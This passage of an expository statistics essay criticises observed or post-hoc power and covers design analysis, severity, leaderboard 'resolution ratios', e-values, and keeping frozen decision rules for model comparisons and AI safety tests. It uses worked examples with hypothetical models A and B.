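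Jacob Cohen, whose textbook did much to popularise power analysis, made a more careful version of the argument. If a study has 80% power to detect a given effect and finds no significant effect, he wrote, the researcher can conclude that the true effect is smaller, with a 20% risk of error. Hoenig and Heisey reply that the 20% depends only on the study's design. For A and B it would be 20% whether B finished 0.3 or 2.0 points ahead, although a 2.0-point lead is much weaker evidence against a true 3-point gap than a 0.3-point lead.

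Not everyone accepts the paradox in this second form. vgherard (2024), in *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, a blog commentary, agrees that observed power is useless but defends the detectable effect as a rough measure of uncertainty. The disagreement is easiest to see in two comparisons with the same observed gap of 1.5 points over 1,050 questions, one with a discordance rate of 12% and the other with 20%:

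| Discordance rate | p-value | Minimum detectable effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.16 | 3.0 points | −0.6 to 3.6 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.9 points | −1.2 to 4.2 |

Under the power argument, the comparison with 12% discordance is stronger evidence of near-equality because its detectable effect is smaller. Hoenig and Heisey call this nonsensical because that comparison also has the smaller p-value. In vgherard's view, their objection treats differences between nonsignificant p-values as meaningful, although these p-values are uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true.

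The confidence intervals suggest that the two sides are answering different questions. The less noisy comparison comes closer to excluding a gap of zero, but unlike the noisier one, it also excludes a gap of 4 points. Evidence against exact equality and evidence against a large gap can grow together. The detectable effect does reflect the evidence against a large gap here, but the interval shows that evidence directly and uses the observed result, which is why vgherard also prefers the interval.

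Hoenig and Heisey raise a stronger objection, which vgherard's reply doesn't address. Suppose evaluators declare "no meaningful difference" whenever the result is not significant and the power to detect a 3-point difference is at least 80%. With 1,050 questions, they would declare this for an observed lead of 2.0 points, even though the interval reaches 4.1. With 10,500 questions, they could not declare it for even a lead of 0.8, because that lead would be significant, although its interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 lies far below 3 points. The more precisely they measure, the smaller a lead has to be before they can call it negligible. An equivalence test avoids this problem because it checks directly whether the gap is within a stated margin.

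*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) still uses the rule. It describes a system of AI agents that tests medical hypotheses on MRI scans and labels each one by formula. A hypothesis is labeled "refuted" if the p-value is at least 0.05 and the power at a preset smallest effect of interest is at least 80%, or if the effect is significant in the wrong direction. With 3 points as the smallest effect, the comparison of A and B would receive that label even though its confidence interval contains both 3 points and 3.5.

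The scheme improves on common practice by labelling a nonsignificant result "underpowered" when its power is low, so a subgroup of 13 patients can't refute anything. But the framework that Stoffl and colleagues cite as their model used equivalence tests, which they replaced with a power condition. The system's reported 81.4% accuracy on 64 hypotheses does not test that substitution, because the reference answers use the same labels.

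### The case for calculating power afterwards

Some statisticians go further than Hoenig and Heisey and say that power loses its meaning after the evaluation, because power is the probability of a significant result and everyone now knows whether the result was significant. Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who runs the blog Replication Index, replied in May 2026 that this confuses an event with the process that produced it. A lottery win remains unlikely after somebody has won. Similarly, if a study had a 10% chance of reaching significance, a researcher who got a significant result was lucky, and getting that result doesn't change the 10%.

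Schimmack is right on this point, but that does not make observed power reliable. The design for A and B has a power curve, and the curve is the same after the evaluation as before. The evaluators don't know where on the curve the true gap lies, and the observed gap is a noisy guide to that.

He replies that planners often face the same problem. In his example, a study with groups of 52 and 74 people finds a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.80. Power at the observed difference is 65%, but across the interval it runs from 6% to 99%. Critics treat that range as proof that power calculated after the fact is uninformative. Yet some of them also recommend planning a replication from the same estimate, adjusted modestly downward. If that replication, with 95 people in each group, found the adjusted effect, its possible power would still range from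 about 7% to 99%. Schimmack concludes that anyone who rejects one calculation for its uncertainty should reject the other. In *Uncertainty limits the use of power analysis*, Pek, Pitt and Wegener (2024) also object to the uncertainty.

This criticism is fair for plans that rely on an earlier estimate, such as a pilot's effect size, but it does not apply to a plan like the one for A and B. The evaluators chose 3 points because buyers would not pay for less, so the figure has no sampling error. Their claim of 80% power is conditional on a 3-point gap, so it is correct whatever the true gap is, provided they had the discordance rate right. Observed power is not conditional in this way, because its calculation uses the gap estimated from the data as if it were the true gap between the models.

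Schimmack also argues that very strong results reveal high power. If z is 6, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 4.04 standard errors, and power at that value is 98%. For A and B, a z of 6 would take a lead of 6.4 points. A second team with another 1,050 questions of the same kind would almost certainly find B ahead as well, and if it didn't, it should look for a change in the questions or the models before blaming chance. Using calculated power this way is reasonable as long as nobody picked the result out of many because it was large, but it never helps with a nonsignificant result. Schimmack concedes this, and an earlier post, Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey*, accepts the central argument for any single test.

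### Power at an effect fixed in advance

Several calculations that are called post-hoc power, or are closely related to it, are used to answer other questions. The simplest calculates power for an effect that does not come from the results. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues call it "power-determination analysis" to avoid the stigma of observed power.

Calculating power after the results is useful when the original researchers reported no plan. Suppose a published evaluation finds no significant difference between two models on 100 shared questions. At a discordance rate of 12%, it had only about a 14% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence against a gap of that size.

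The calculation also helps if the sample shrinks. Suppose a fault in the grading software removes 150 of the evaluators' 1,050 questions, and the answers don't affect which questions are lost. The power to detect 3 points falls from 80% to about 74%, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 3.0 points to about 3.2. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend recalculating the detectable effect in such cases, for instance when psychologists exclude participants who responded too fast or too slowly.

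Power calculated after the results doesn't support a conclusion about the size of the true gap. Low power means a nonsignificant result was likely whether or not a true gap existed, and high power means the test was sensitive. In both cases, the evidence about the gap is in the estimate and its interval.

### Exaggerated and wrong-sign estimates

Power is the chance of a significant result. Gelman and Carlin (2014) propose calculating two kinds of error that significant results can have. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, such as one that shows A ahead when B is better. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, measured by how much significant estimates overstate the true effect on average.

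*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure for design analysis. Researchers first choose a plausible effect, based on theory, earlier literature or expert judgement. They then simulate the study many times (100,000 in the paper), assuming that effect is true. Power is the share of simulations that reach significance. Among the significant results, the exaggeration ratio is the average size of the estimates divided by the true effect, and the Type S error is the share with the wrong sign.

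In one example, the plausible difference between two groups is 0.20 standard deviations and each group has 33 people. If the true difference is 0.20, power is 13%. Significant estimates would overstate the difference by a factor of 3.11 on average (the exaggeration ratio), and 2% of them would have the wrong sign (the Type S error). An estimate must be at least 0.49 in either direction to reach significance, so no significant estimate can be close to 0.20.

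The same calculation for A and B, with 1,050 questions and a standard error of 1.07 points, gives:

| True gap (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.6 points | 5.1 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 2.6 points | 2.6 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 2.8 points | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 3.4 points | 1.1 | Below 0.01% |

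The third column barely changes over the first three rows. If the true gap is 1.5 points or less, a significant lead will average about 2.6 to 2.8 points, so the size of a reported win does little to distinguish a true gap of 0.5 from one of 1.5. A reader who believes that new versions of a model usually improve by about a point should therefore expect a significant result from this design to be more than twice the true improvement.

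In a small, noisy study, only overestimates can reach significance, so a significant result is a reason to expect a true effect smaller than the estimate. Altoè and colleagues also describe a fallacy that the calculation corrects. A researcher may think that an effect must be especially strong to reach significance in such a study.

Researchers can run this analysis before or after they collect data. Stephen Senn argued in 2002 that power is irrelevant to interpreting completed studies, and Gelman disagreed in a 2017 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis*. Whether the analysis is informative after the results depends on where the plausible effect comes from. If the evaluators entered the observed 1.5 points, they would get a ratio of 1.8, but that ratio would be just another transformation of the p-value. Altoè and colleagues therefore insist on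 an effect from outside the data.

The analysis has two limits. First, it depends on a guess about the plausible effect, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can reach different conclusions about the same study, although each has to put their guess on record. Second, it cannot correct an estimate, because dividing a winning lead by the exaggeration ratio gives back, on average, the true gap that the evaluators assumed at the start. The table does not apply to the actual result, which was not significant. It applies to a significant result that a reader might see from another team after several teams had tried.

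### Average power across many studies

The observed power of a single study is too noisy to be useful, but averages are less noisy, and Schimmack mainly defends using observed power for sets of studies. If five studies each had a 30% chance of a significant result, the chance of all five being significant would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A report of five significant results would then be hard to believe unless some failures went unpublished.

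The same argument applies to AI evaluation. Suppose a developer announces ten comparisons in which its model beats a rival by about 2.3 points, each on 1,050 separate questions. Each result has a p-value of about 0.03 and an observed power of about 58%. If the true power of each comparison were 58%, all ten would succeed about 0.4% of the time, so readers would have good reason to ask how many comparisons the developer had run. They could not tell which of the ten were flukes. They would also need to check that the comparisons were independent, because comparisons against the same rival on overlapping questions would tend to succeed or fail together, which would make ten successes much less surprising.

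Schimmack gives a worked example of nonsignificant results too. A researcher plans four studies with 128 participants each, to detect a difference of 0.50 standard deviations with 80% power, and finds differences of 0, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. The average is 0.15, which would give each study about 13% power. The post uses a standard error of 0.044 for this average, half the correct value of 0.088 for two equal groups totaling 512 people. With the correct value, the average is still about four standard errors below 0.50, and even at the top of its 95% confidence interval, around 0.32, each study would have had only about 45% power. Pooling the studies made the effect estimate precise enough to show that the planning assumption was too optimistic.

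For large literatures, Schimmack and colleagues developed z-curve, a statistical model that uses the z-values of significant results to estimate the distribution of z-values across all tests, published or not. It also estimates the expected discovery rate, the share of all tests that should have reached significance. This rate differs from average power if some of the tested hypotheses are true nulls. For example, if half the hypotheses in a field are true nulls and tests of the rest have 80% power, the expected rate at a 5% significance threshold is 42.5%. Readers compare the expected rate with the share of published results that are significant. Psychology journals used to report significant results in more than 90% of cases, but only 36% of the Open Science Collaboration's replications succeeded.

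Readers can check a literature informally without software. Replication Index's *Pek Mate* (2025) advises them to be sceptical if most p-values lie between 0.05 and 0.005, and to have more confidence if most are below 0.005. In the table of observed power, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 50% and 0.005 to 80%.

Rafi objects that average power is as redundant as the figure for a single study and that its interval estimates are unstable even under ideal conditions, citing work by McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2020). The redundancy objection is weak here because any summary of published p-values, including an ordinary meta-analysis, is a function of those p-values and can still show a pattern that no single value shows. The instability objection is more serious. It means that a point estimate of average power for a modest number of studies deserves little trust, and that a gap between expected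 and observed success rates is meaningful only if it is larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. Schimmack accepts that bias and imprecision in these estimates are still open questions.

That dispute doesn't affect the case of A and B, because the evaluators have only one result. The average over one result is its observed power, 29%.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers another way to use the sampling distribution after the results are in. She holds that a claim is well tested only if it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's “Statistical Inference as Severe Testing”* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collects responses to her 2018 book, including a supportive review by the psychologist Brian Haig.

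To find how severely the data have tested the claim "the true gap is less than 3 points", the evaluators suppose that the gap is exactly 3 and ask how often they would then see a lead larger than the one they got. For the observed 1.5 points,

severity = Φ((3 − 1.5) ÷ 1.07) ≈ 92%.

The calculation resembles power at 3 points, but it uses the observed lead instead of the significance threshold, which removes the paradox. Power at 3 points is 80% whatever the result, while severity for the same claim would be 99% if B had led by 0.3 points and 83% if B had led by 2.0. A smaller lead gives better support for a small gap, as it should.

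Evaluators can repeat the calculation for any claim. Here, the claim "less than 2 points" has a severity of 68%, and "less than 4 points" has a severity of 99%. Haig sees this as an advantage over a standard confidence interval, which only separates the values inside it from those outside, even though some values inside have been tested much less severely than others.

Severity adds no new evidence either. The 92% is one minus the one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the true gap is 3 points, and calculating severity for every possible gap gives the same information as the full set of one-sided confidence bounds. Severity improves on the power argument because it uses the observed gap and applies to a specific claim. It doesn't measure how probable that claim is, and it depends on every assumption behind the standard error. If the 1,050 questions came in clusters, for example, 92% would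 be too high.

### The resolution ratio for leaderboards

Observed power can appear under another name. Kotawala, whose work on paired sample sizes appears above, proposes that leaderboards publish a "resolution ratio" for each pair of models, defined as the number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power at an alpha of 0.05. Kotawala calls the gap "resolvable" if the ratio is at least 1 and "unresolved" if it is smaller.

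The required number for A and B at the observed gap is 7.85 × 0.12 ÷ 0.015², or about 4,190 questions, so the ratio is 1,050 ÷ 4,190, or 0.25. The sample size cancels out of the general formula, which leaves

resolution ratio = z² ÷ 2.80².

A ratio of 1 therefore means that z is 2.80. Observed power is then Φ(2.80 − 1.96) = Φ(0.84), or 80%. For any other ratio q, observed power is Φ(2.80 × √q − 1.96). Kotawala states that the ratio for a single pair adds no information beyond the p-value. The table applies the conversion to A and B and to three leaderboard pairs. HellaSwag tests the choice of plausible endings for short passages, and the ranks refer to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro.

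| Pair | Resolution ratio | p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 29% |
| Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag | 0.50 | 0.049 | 51% |
| Ranks 8 and 9 on MMLU-Pro | 0.92 | 0.007 | 77% |
| Ranks 5 and 6 on MMLU-Pro | 2.08 | 0.00005 | 98% |

A result becomes significant at 0.05 when the ratio reaches 0.49. Results with ratios between 0.49 and 1, including ranks 8 and 9, are therefore significant but still "unresolved". Requiring a ratio of 1 is the same as requiring a p-value below about 0.005.

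Kotawala expects the ratio to be compared with observed power, but denies that it involves the error Hoenig and Heisey criticised. Kotawala says the ratio is meant to help benchmark designers learn how many questions a gap of the displayed size would require, not to argue that a particular ranking is true or false. Kotawala adds that a ratio below 1 neither shows that two models are equal nor overturns a p-value.

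This is a reasonable account of the sample-size figure. Someone building a larger benchmark may well ask how many questions it needs to detect a gap of 0.9 points. That is a planning question, with 0.9 points as the target.

However, the observed gap is an unstable target, especially for the close pairs that matter most on a leaderboard. On the Winogrande benchmark, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B disagreed on 241 questions, and one model led by a single question. The formula gives a required size of about 2.4 million questions. With a lead of two questions, it would have given about 600,000. Kotawala acknowledges the problem, advises reading the 2.4 million figure as "far beyond resolution", and provides bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the questions. For three of the seven closest pairs on the older leaderboard, those intervals include the actual benchmark size.

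Kotawala tested the sample-size formula against real data. For three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, tests on random draws of the prescribed size reached significance about 80% of the time, as intended. But the draws came from the same answers that had produced the gap, so the observed gap was the true gap in these tests. This shows that the arithmetic works, but not whether a new set of questions would produce a gap of the same size.

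The paper uses the ratio to judge displayed rankings as well as to design evaluations. Its main finding is that 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard and 4 of 9 adjacent ranks on another are unresolved, and under its checklist for authors, a gap is supported when the ratio is at least 1. These verdicts use a threshold of 0.005. A strict threshold is fine for leaderboards, where visitors read many comparisons at once, but a leaderboard that adopts one should present it as a significance threshold.

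Finally, Kotawala argues that the ratio combines more naturally than p-values with corrections for multiple comparisons and clustered questions. Those corrections matter a great deal. Between ranks 5 and 6, allowing for the clustering of questions by subject raises the required sample from 5,787 to 39,009, more than three times the size of the benchmark, and the p-value from 0.00005 to about 0.12. But the change comes from the larger standard error, and a corrected p-value or interval would show it equally well. The ratio can even hide the difference between this pair and ranks 4 and 5, which also become unresolved after the correction but still have a p-value of about 0.009 under the normal approximation.

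A benchmark designer can use the minimum detectable effect, which is also on Kotawala's checklist, as a diagnostic that does not depend on the observed gap. The models ranked 8 and 9 disagreed on about 12% of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, so if the questions are independent, the benchmark has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.9 points between two such models. The models ranked 6 and 7 disagreed on 24%, which raises the detectable gap to about 1.25 points. These calculations use the data only to estimate the noise, and would give the same results if the two models in a pair had swapped ranks.

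## Why should a power calculation not change a frozen rule?

B finished 1.5 points ahead of A with a p-value of 0.16, but the frozen rule requires a p-value below 0.05. Suppose the colleague who reported an observed power of 29% argues that the evaluation was too weak to find a gap this small, so the evaluators should raise alpha to 0.20 and declare B better.

An alpha of 0.20 might have been sensible before the evaluation, at least for a low-stakes, reversible decision. Now the evaluators would be choosing it because they know B missed the 0.05 threshold. *A reckless guide to P-values* (Lew, 2019) distinguishes evidence, which is local, from error rates, which are global. The p-value of 0.16 concerns only these 1,050 questions, while the 5% error rate applies to the whole procedure and so depends on what the evaluators would have done with every other set of answers they might have collected.

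### An excuse that covers every miss

The evaluators settled on 1,050 questions knowing they had a 20% chance of missing a 3-point gap. That chance is the same whatever the result, so if it justified overturning one result below the threshold, it would justify overturning all of them. B would then win whenever it was ahead, and a B that is no better than A would win half the time instead of 2.5% of the time.

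If the colleague promises to appeal to the power calculation only when the result is close, say when the p-value is below 0.20, then the p-value determines which failures are overturned. The power calculation has no effect on the decision, so the evaluators are running a test with an alpha of 0.20.

Every miss in this test has an observed power below about 50%, so "observed power was low" only restates that B missed. A lower cut-off would let weaker evidence pass while stronger evidence failed. If the evaluators accepted B after misses with an observed power below 30%, they would accept the lead of 1.5 points (29%) but reject a lead of 2.0 (46%). If they instead accepted B after misses with an observed power of at least 30%, they would be running a test with an alpha of about 0.15.

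Sometimes the data show that the design was weaker than planned. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions instead of the expected 12%, which cuts the power to detect 3 points to about 58%. Nobody knew this beforehand, but the lower power still doesn't depend on which model is ahead, so it too would excuse every miss. It also gives no reason to relax the threshold, because it makes misses more common without making the test unfair to B. The extra noise raises the standard error to 1.38 points and the lead that B needs to about 2.7 points, and equal models still produce a false winner 5% of the time.

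### What revised rules do to the error rate

The table shows how often the evaluators would wrongly name a winner if A and B were equally good and the evaluators always responded to a miss in the same way. They would name B in half of those cases.

| Response to a miss | Lead that wins (points) | False winners |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen rule) | 2.1 | 5% |
| Add 1,050 questions and test all 2,100 at 0.05 | 2.1 at first, or 1.5 over all 2,100 | 8.3% |
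| Switch to a one-sided test in favour of the leader | 1.8 | 10% |
| Raise alpha to 0.20 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Name whichever model is ahead | Any | 100% |

A one-sided test puts the whole 5% on one side, so the leader needs to be ahead by only 1.645 standard errors. If the evaluators had committed to B's side in advance, the error rate would be 5%. If they pick the side after seeing who leads, each side has a 5% chance of producing a false winner, for a total of 10%. B's one-sided p-value is 0.08, so switching to a one-sided test would not have made B the winner.

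Doubling the data looks more innocent, since more questions give a better estimate. If the models are equal, 5% of evaluations are significant after 1,050 questions. The other 95% get a second chance, and enough of them cross the threshold at 2,100 questions to add another 3.3%. The lead from the first half is the problem, because it counts again in the second test. If B's lead stayed at 1.5 points over all 2,100 questions, the p-value would fall to 0.047. An equally good B that happened to start 1.5 points ahead would win the pooled test about 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a test on the new questions alone. (Evaluators who plan the second look can correct for it with a stricter threshold.)

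Raising alpha to 0.20 increases the power to detect a 3-point gap from 80% to 94%, but it also produces four times as many false winners. A reader who sees "B is better, alpha 0.05" has no way of knowing about the extra false winners.

Nobody can check the objection that the evaluators changed the rule only once, for a good reason, while the table describes people who do it every time. The evaluators themselves may not know whether they would have chosen an alpha of 0.25 if the p-value had been 0.24. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, points out that outsiders usually cannot see whether researchers set alpha before or after looking at the data, and suggests that this is why nearly everyone uses a standard 0.05. Freezing the rule puts alpha in writing before anyone has a reason to prefer a particular value.

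### One harmful answer in 300 prompts

The same reasoning applies to a safety test, where the error to guard against is passing a dangerous model. Suppose a model passes if it gives no harmful answer to 300 independent prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The test also often fails safer models. A model that gives harmful answers 0.2% of the time passes with probability 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55%.

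A new model gives one harmful answer. Its developers say that even a safe model had only a 55% chance of passing, so one failure should not count against it. Their figure is correct, but the people who wrote the test could have calculated it before sending any prompts. It doesn't depend on the result, so it would be the same if the model had given two harmful answers, or ten.

If the developers excuse one harmful answer, a model with a 1% harm rate passes about 20% of the time. The chance of exactly one harmful answer is 300 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹, or 14.9%, which adds to the original 4.9% chance of none. Excusing two raises the pass rate to 42%.

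They could have designed a test that was fairer to safe models without passing more dangerous ones, but it needs more prompts:

| Prompts | Harmful answers allowed | 1% model passes | 0.2% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 300 | 1 | 20% | 88% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |

The complaint about the 55% is therefore a good argument for a test with 473 or 628 prompts. The developers can still run such a test on fresh prompts after the failure, and it will have its own 5% error rate. But a second test gives a bad model another chance to pass. If the developers run the 473-prompt test after any failure on the first, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time passes one or the other 9.6% of the time. If they run it only after a failure with a single harmful answer, the figure is 5.6%. Because unlimited retesting would eventually let a bad model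 pass, the report should include both results.

Extending the old run is worse than starting again. If the developers keep the 300 answers, add 173 prompts and pass the model if no more harmful answers appear, a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 7.5% chance of passing overall.

### If the rule was unwise from the start

Critics of a frozen rule are sometimes right. The evaluators may have copied the 0.05 significance threshold from habit, or the safety team may have chosen 300 prompts because that was what the budget allowed. Refusing to change a bad rule can look bureaucratic.

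Any flaw in the rule existed before the results and affects passes as well as misses. If 1,050 questions are too few to judge a small gap, a significant lead for B would also have been doubtful, because significant leads from this design exaggerate small gaps. An evaluator who raises the weakness only when B misses is objecting to the result. A useful check is whether the same person would have demanded the same change if B had passed.

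Before the results are in, a rule with too little power can simply be amended. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested whether longer reasoning makes language models less accurate on questions without a settled answer, such as ethical dilemmas and forecasts of one-off events. The original criterion compared two coefficients and required the harm on such questions to outweigh the general effect of reasoning length. Bogdan reports replacing it, before collecting data, with a criterion that required a posterior probability above 0.95 that the effect was in the predicted direction and a drop in accuracy of more than 6 percentage points. The paper still reports the original comparison as an effect size. The measured drop was 17.3 points. If Bogdan had made the same amendment for the same reasons after seeing the data, readers could not have distinguished it from an attempt to rescue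 the prediction.

After the results are in, critics can still publish their case against the rule and apply a better one to new data. Lew proposes a similar remedy, despite thinking that fixed thresholds suit few laboratory experiments. Evidence and error rates often conflict when researchers adjust their analysis to the data, and repeating the key experiment resolves the conflict by providing a fresh dataset.

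Lew objects to thresholds because results with p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide nearly the same evidence and should not lead to opposite conclusions. This is true, but moving the threshold to 0.20 creates the same problem for 0.19 and 0.21. It is better to report the estimate and the p-value next to the verdict, so that readers don't have to infer the evidence from the verdict alone.

### If missed effects are costly too

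A strict threshold reduces false wins but can miss too many real improvements. Suppose evaluators run 200 comparisons like this one, and the new model is 3 points better in 100 of them and no better in the other 100. With an alpha of 0.05, they would declare about 2.5 false wins for new models and miss 20 real improvements. With an alpha of 0.20, they would declare 10 false wins and miss about 6 improvements. The looser rule makes fewer mistakes overall and is better unless a false win is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a miss.

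So the colleague may be right that 0.20 suits this decision. That is a reason to use 0.20 in all 200 comparisons, not just for the one model whose miss disappointed somebody, and to tell readers that a model no better than its rival has a 10% chance of being declared the winner. If evaluators relax the rule only for models they favour, the final list of winners will partly reflect their preferences.

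In safety testing, a miss delays or stops the release of a safe model. The developers whose model gave one harmful answer in 300 prompts may have lost weeks. They could have guarded against this by planning 173 more prompts, whereas excusing the failure afterwards shifts the burden to users.

### The Bayesian and likelihood view

Many Bayesian statisticians, and others who measure evidence with likelihood ratios, reject the idea that error rates should depend on data nobody collected. They judge evidence by how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. If two teams have the same 2,100 answers, those answers support the same conclusion, even if one team planned 2,100 questions and the other stopped at 1,050 and then decided to continue. On this view, the 8.3% in the table describes the second team's procedure and has no bearing on what its data show.

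This is a serious position, but it offers the colleague no help. Power is also a probability over data that nobody collected, so an analysis that ignores the stopping rule ignores power for the same reason. What remains is the likelihood ratio. For the hypothesis that B is 3 points better against the hypothesis of no gap,

likelihood ratio = exp(2.80 × z − 2.80² ÷ 2),

where 2.80 is the 3-point gap in standard errors. For B's lead of 1.5 points, z is 1.40 and the ratio is exactly 1. The observed lead is halfway between the two hypotheses, so it favours neither. Even at the frozen threshold of 2.1 points the ratio is only about 4.8.

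The safety test works out similarly. With no harmful answers in 300 prompts, the data are about 11 times as probable for a 0.2% model as for a 1% model. With one harmful answer, the ratio falls to 2.2. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely at the start, the probability of having the 1% model would be 8% in the first case and 31% in the second. A result with one failure is therefore still slight evidence for the safer model, which is worth knowing. But this Bayesian calculation counts the failure in full, and the test's 55% power does not cancel it.

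Bayesians and frequentists do disagree about extending the data. Suppose the evaluators start with a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible, and keep adding questions until the posterior probability that B is ahead exceeds 97.5%. If the models are equal, the probability will eventually pass that threshold, although it may take a very long time, so a critic can object that the procedure is certain to mislead. A Bayesian can reply that someone who takes exact equality seriously should not use a flat prior, which gives it zero probability. If the evaluators instead use the likelihood ratio against equality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 when the models are equal is at most 5%.

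That reply relies on choosing the hypotheses and the threshold before the data arrive. Bogdan's criterion was Bayesian and frozen. If the posterior probability had come out at 0.85, lowering the requirement from 0.95 to 0.80 would have prompted the same question as raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.20.

### Choosing alpha after the data

A growing body of statistical theory lets researchers choose alpha after seeing the data, which seems to undermine the case for freezing it. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) shows why they might want to, using the example of a vaccine trial planned to decide whether to vaccinate people over 60. The result is much stronger than expected and the virus is spreading faster, so officials now consider vaccinating everyone over 40, which would be a more serious mistake if the vaccine doesn't work. They need to know whether the evidence is strong enough for a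 decision that nobody had in mind when setting alpha.

Ordinary p-values can't answer that safely. Grünwald assigns a cost of 20 units to vaccinating the over-60s with a useless vaccine, 100 to vaccinating the over-40s and 500 to vaccinating everyone. The aim is to keep the average cost at or below 1 unit if the vaccine is useless. An obvious rule is to take the most drastic action for which the p-value times the cost is at most 1, which gives cut-offs of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. The average cost is then

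0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6 units,

or 2.6 times the limit. In another example, the data influence which of the three actions officials consider at all. Grünwald puts the average cost there at 3 units. Under the rule as stated it comes to 2, because p-values between 0.01 and 0.02 would lead to no action, but that is still twice the limit.

The alternative is an e-value, a number of zero or more whose average over repeated studies is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. When the null is true, an e-value reaches 20 in at most 5% of studies, so a researcher can reject the null at an alpha of 0.05 when the e-value is at least 20. For any alpha, the threshold is 1 ÷ alpha. The likelihood ratio above is an e-value. Grünwald proves that decisions based on an e-value keep the average loss within the limit even if the data influenced the choice of actions and losses, provided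 the researchers chose the e-value's formula before seeing the data.

Koning shows how much an after-the-fact alpha distorts ordinary tests. The measure is the actual false-positive rate divided by the claimed one, averaged over the levels that researchers end up claiming, and it should be at most 1. If researchers claim significance at 1% when the p-value allows it and at 5% otherwise, the average is 1.8. The same calculation for the colleague's proposal, with a claim at 5% when the p-value is below 0.05 and at 20% when it is between 0.05 and 0.20, gives

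0.05 ÷ 0.05 + 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 1.75.

So the distortion remains even if the evaluators openly label B's win as significant at 20%. If they always claimed significance at whatever the p-value was, the average would be infinite. Koning proves that a p-value allows a free choice of alpha only if its reciprocal is an e-value. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) reaches a matching result for decision rules, which is that any rule that no other rule improves on must be based on e-values. If alpha is fixed in advance, the theory reduces to Neyman and Pearson's classical test.

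Being free to choose the significance level after seeing the data reduces a test's power. In Koning's example, which uses one observation to choose between averages of 0 and 1, the classical test at 5% rejects when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 3.14, while the e-value test requires 20. For A and B, a test with the frozen rule's 2.5% chance of a false win for B would require a likelihood ratio of 40. B would have to lead by about 2.9 points instead of 2.1, and the power to detect a 3-point gap would fall from 80% to about 53%. The guarantee also holds only on average over the levels that researchers choose, not for each level separately. Koning shows that requiring it for each level would leave no useful tests. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents the average as one natural definition among other possible ones.

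E-values would not have helped B in any case. With a 3-point gap as the alternative, its e-value is 1, which permits rejection only at an alpha of 100%. Even if the evaluators chose a gap of exactly 1.5 points as the alternative with hindsight, the likelihood ratio against zero would be 2.7, which corresponds to an alpha of 37%.

The evaluators could get a larger e-value by changing the formula. One valid e-value equals 5 when the p-value is at most 0.20 and zero otherwise. Had they chosen it beforehand, B's result would have justified rejection at 20%. Choosing it now is the colleague's proposal in different notation, and it breaks the one condition that Grünwald's theorem places on the formula. This theory is also hard to combine with a power argument. Koning finds that the traditional idea of power does not carry over to tests with a free alpha, because such a test always rejects at some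 level, so there is no rejection probability to calculate.

### Overriding a result openly

A frozen rule determines the result of the test, but people can consider other things when they decide what to do next. The buyers may choose B because it is faster or its supplier offers better terms. A release committee may approve the model that gave one harmful answer in 300 prompts because the answer was mild and a filter would have caught it. The committee may also cite the test's 55% power, since it is fair to give weight to other evidence when a test fails 45% of safe models.

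A committee that approves a release after a failed test should record that the model failed and why it approved the release anyway, rather than record a pass "after adjusting for power". Suppose a company tests 20 models that each have a 1% harm rate. Under the frozen rule, about one passes. If the company quietly excuses single failures, its records will show about four passes, and a reader who trusts the 5% error rate will trust all four. If it overrides the rule openly, its records will show about one pass and three overrides, so the reader can see how often the company set its own test aside and check whether the overridden models later caused trouble.

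*Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026), a framework for decisions in early cancer trials, uses the same separation. Its designers choose thresholds by simulation, freeze them, and then check them with a larger set of simulations. If a frozen threshold fails its criterion, the result is "scientific adjudication, not automatic recalibration or replacement". People must review the failure and decide what to do, and the software may not substitute a threshold that would have passed. The threshold also stays the same if another value looks only slightly better in the new simulations.

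### Studies that kept their rules

Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) included a power calculation that could have served as an excuse to change its frozen rule. The study examined whether language models show human biases and whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduces them. Jhang published the plan in October 2026, before the main data collection, with 45 tests across five model configurations and a smallest effect of interest for each experiment.

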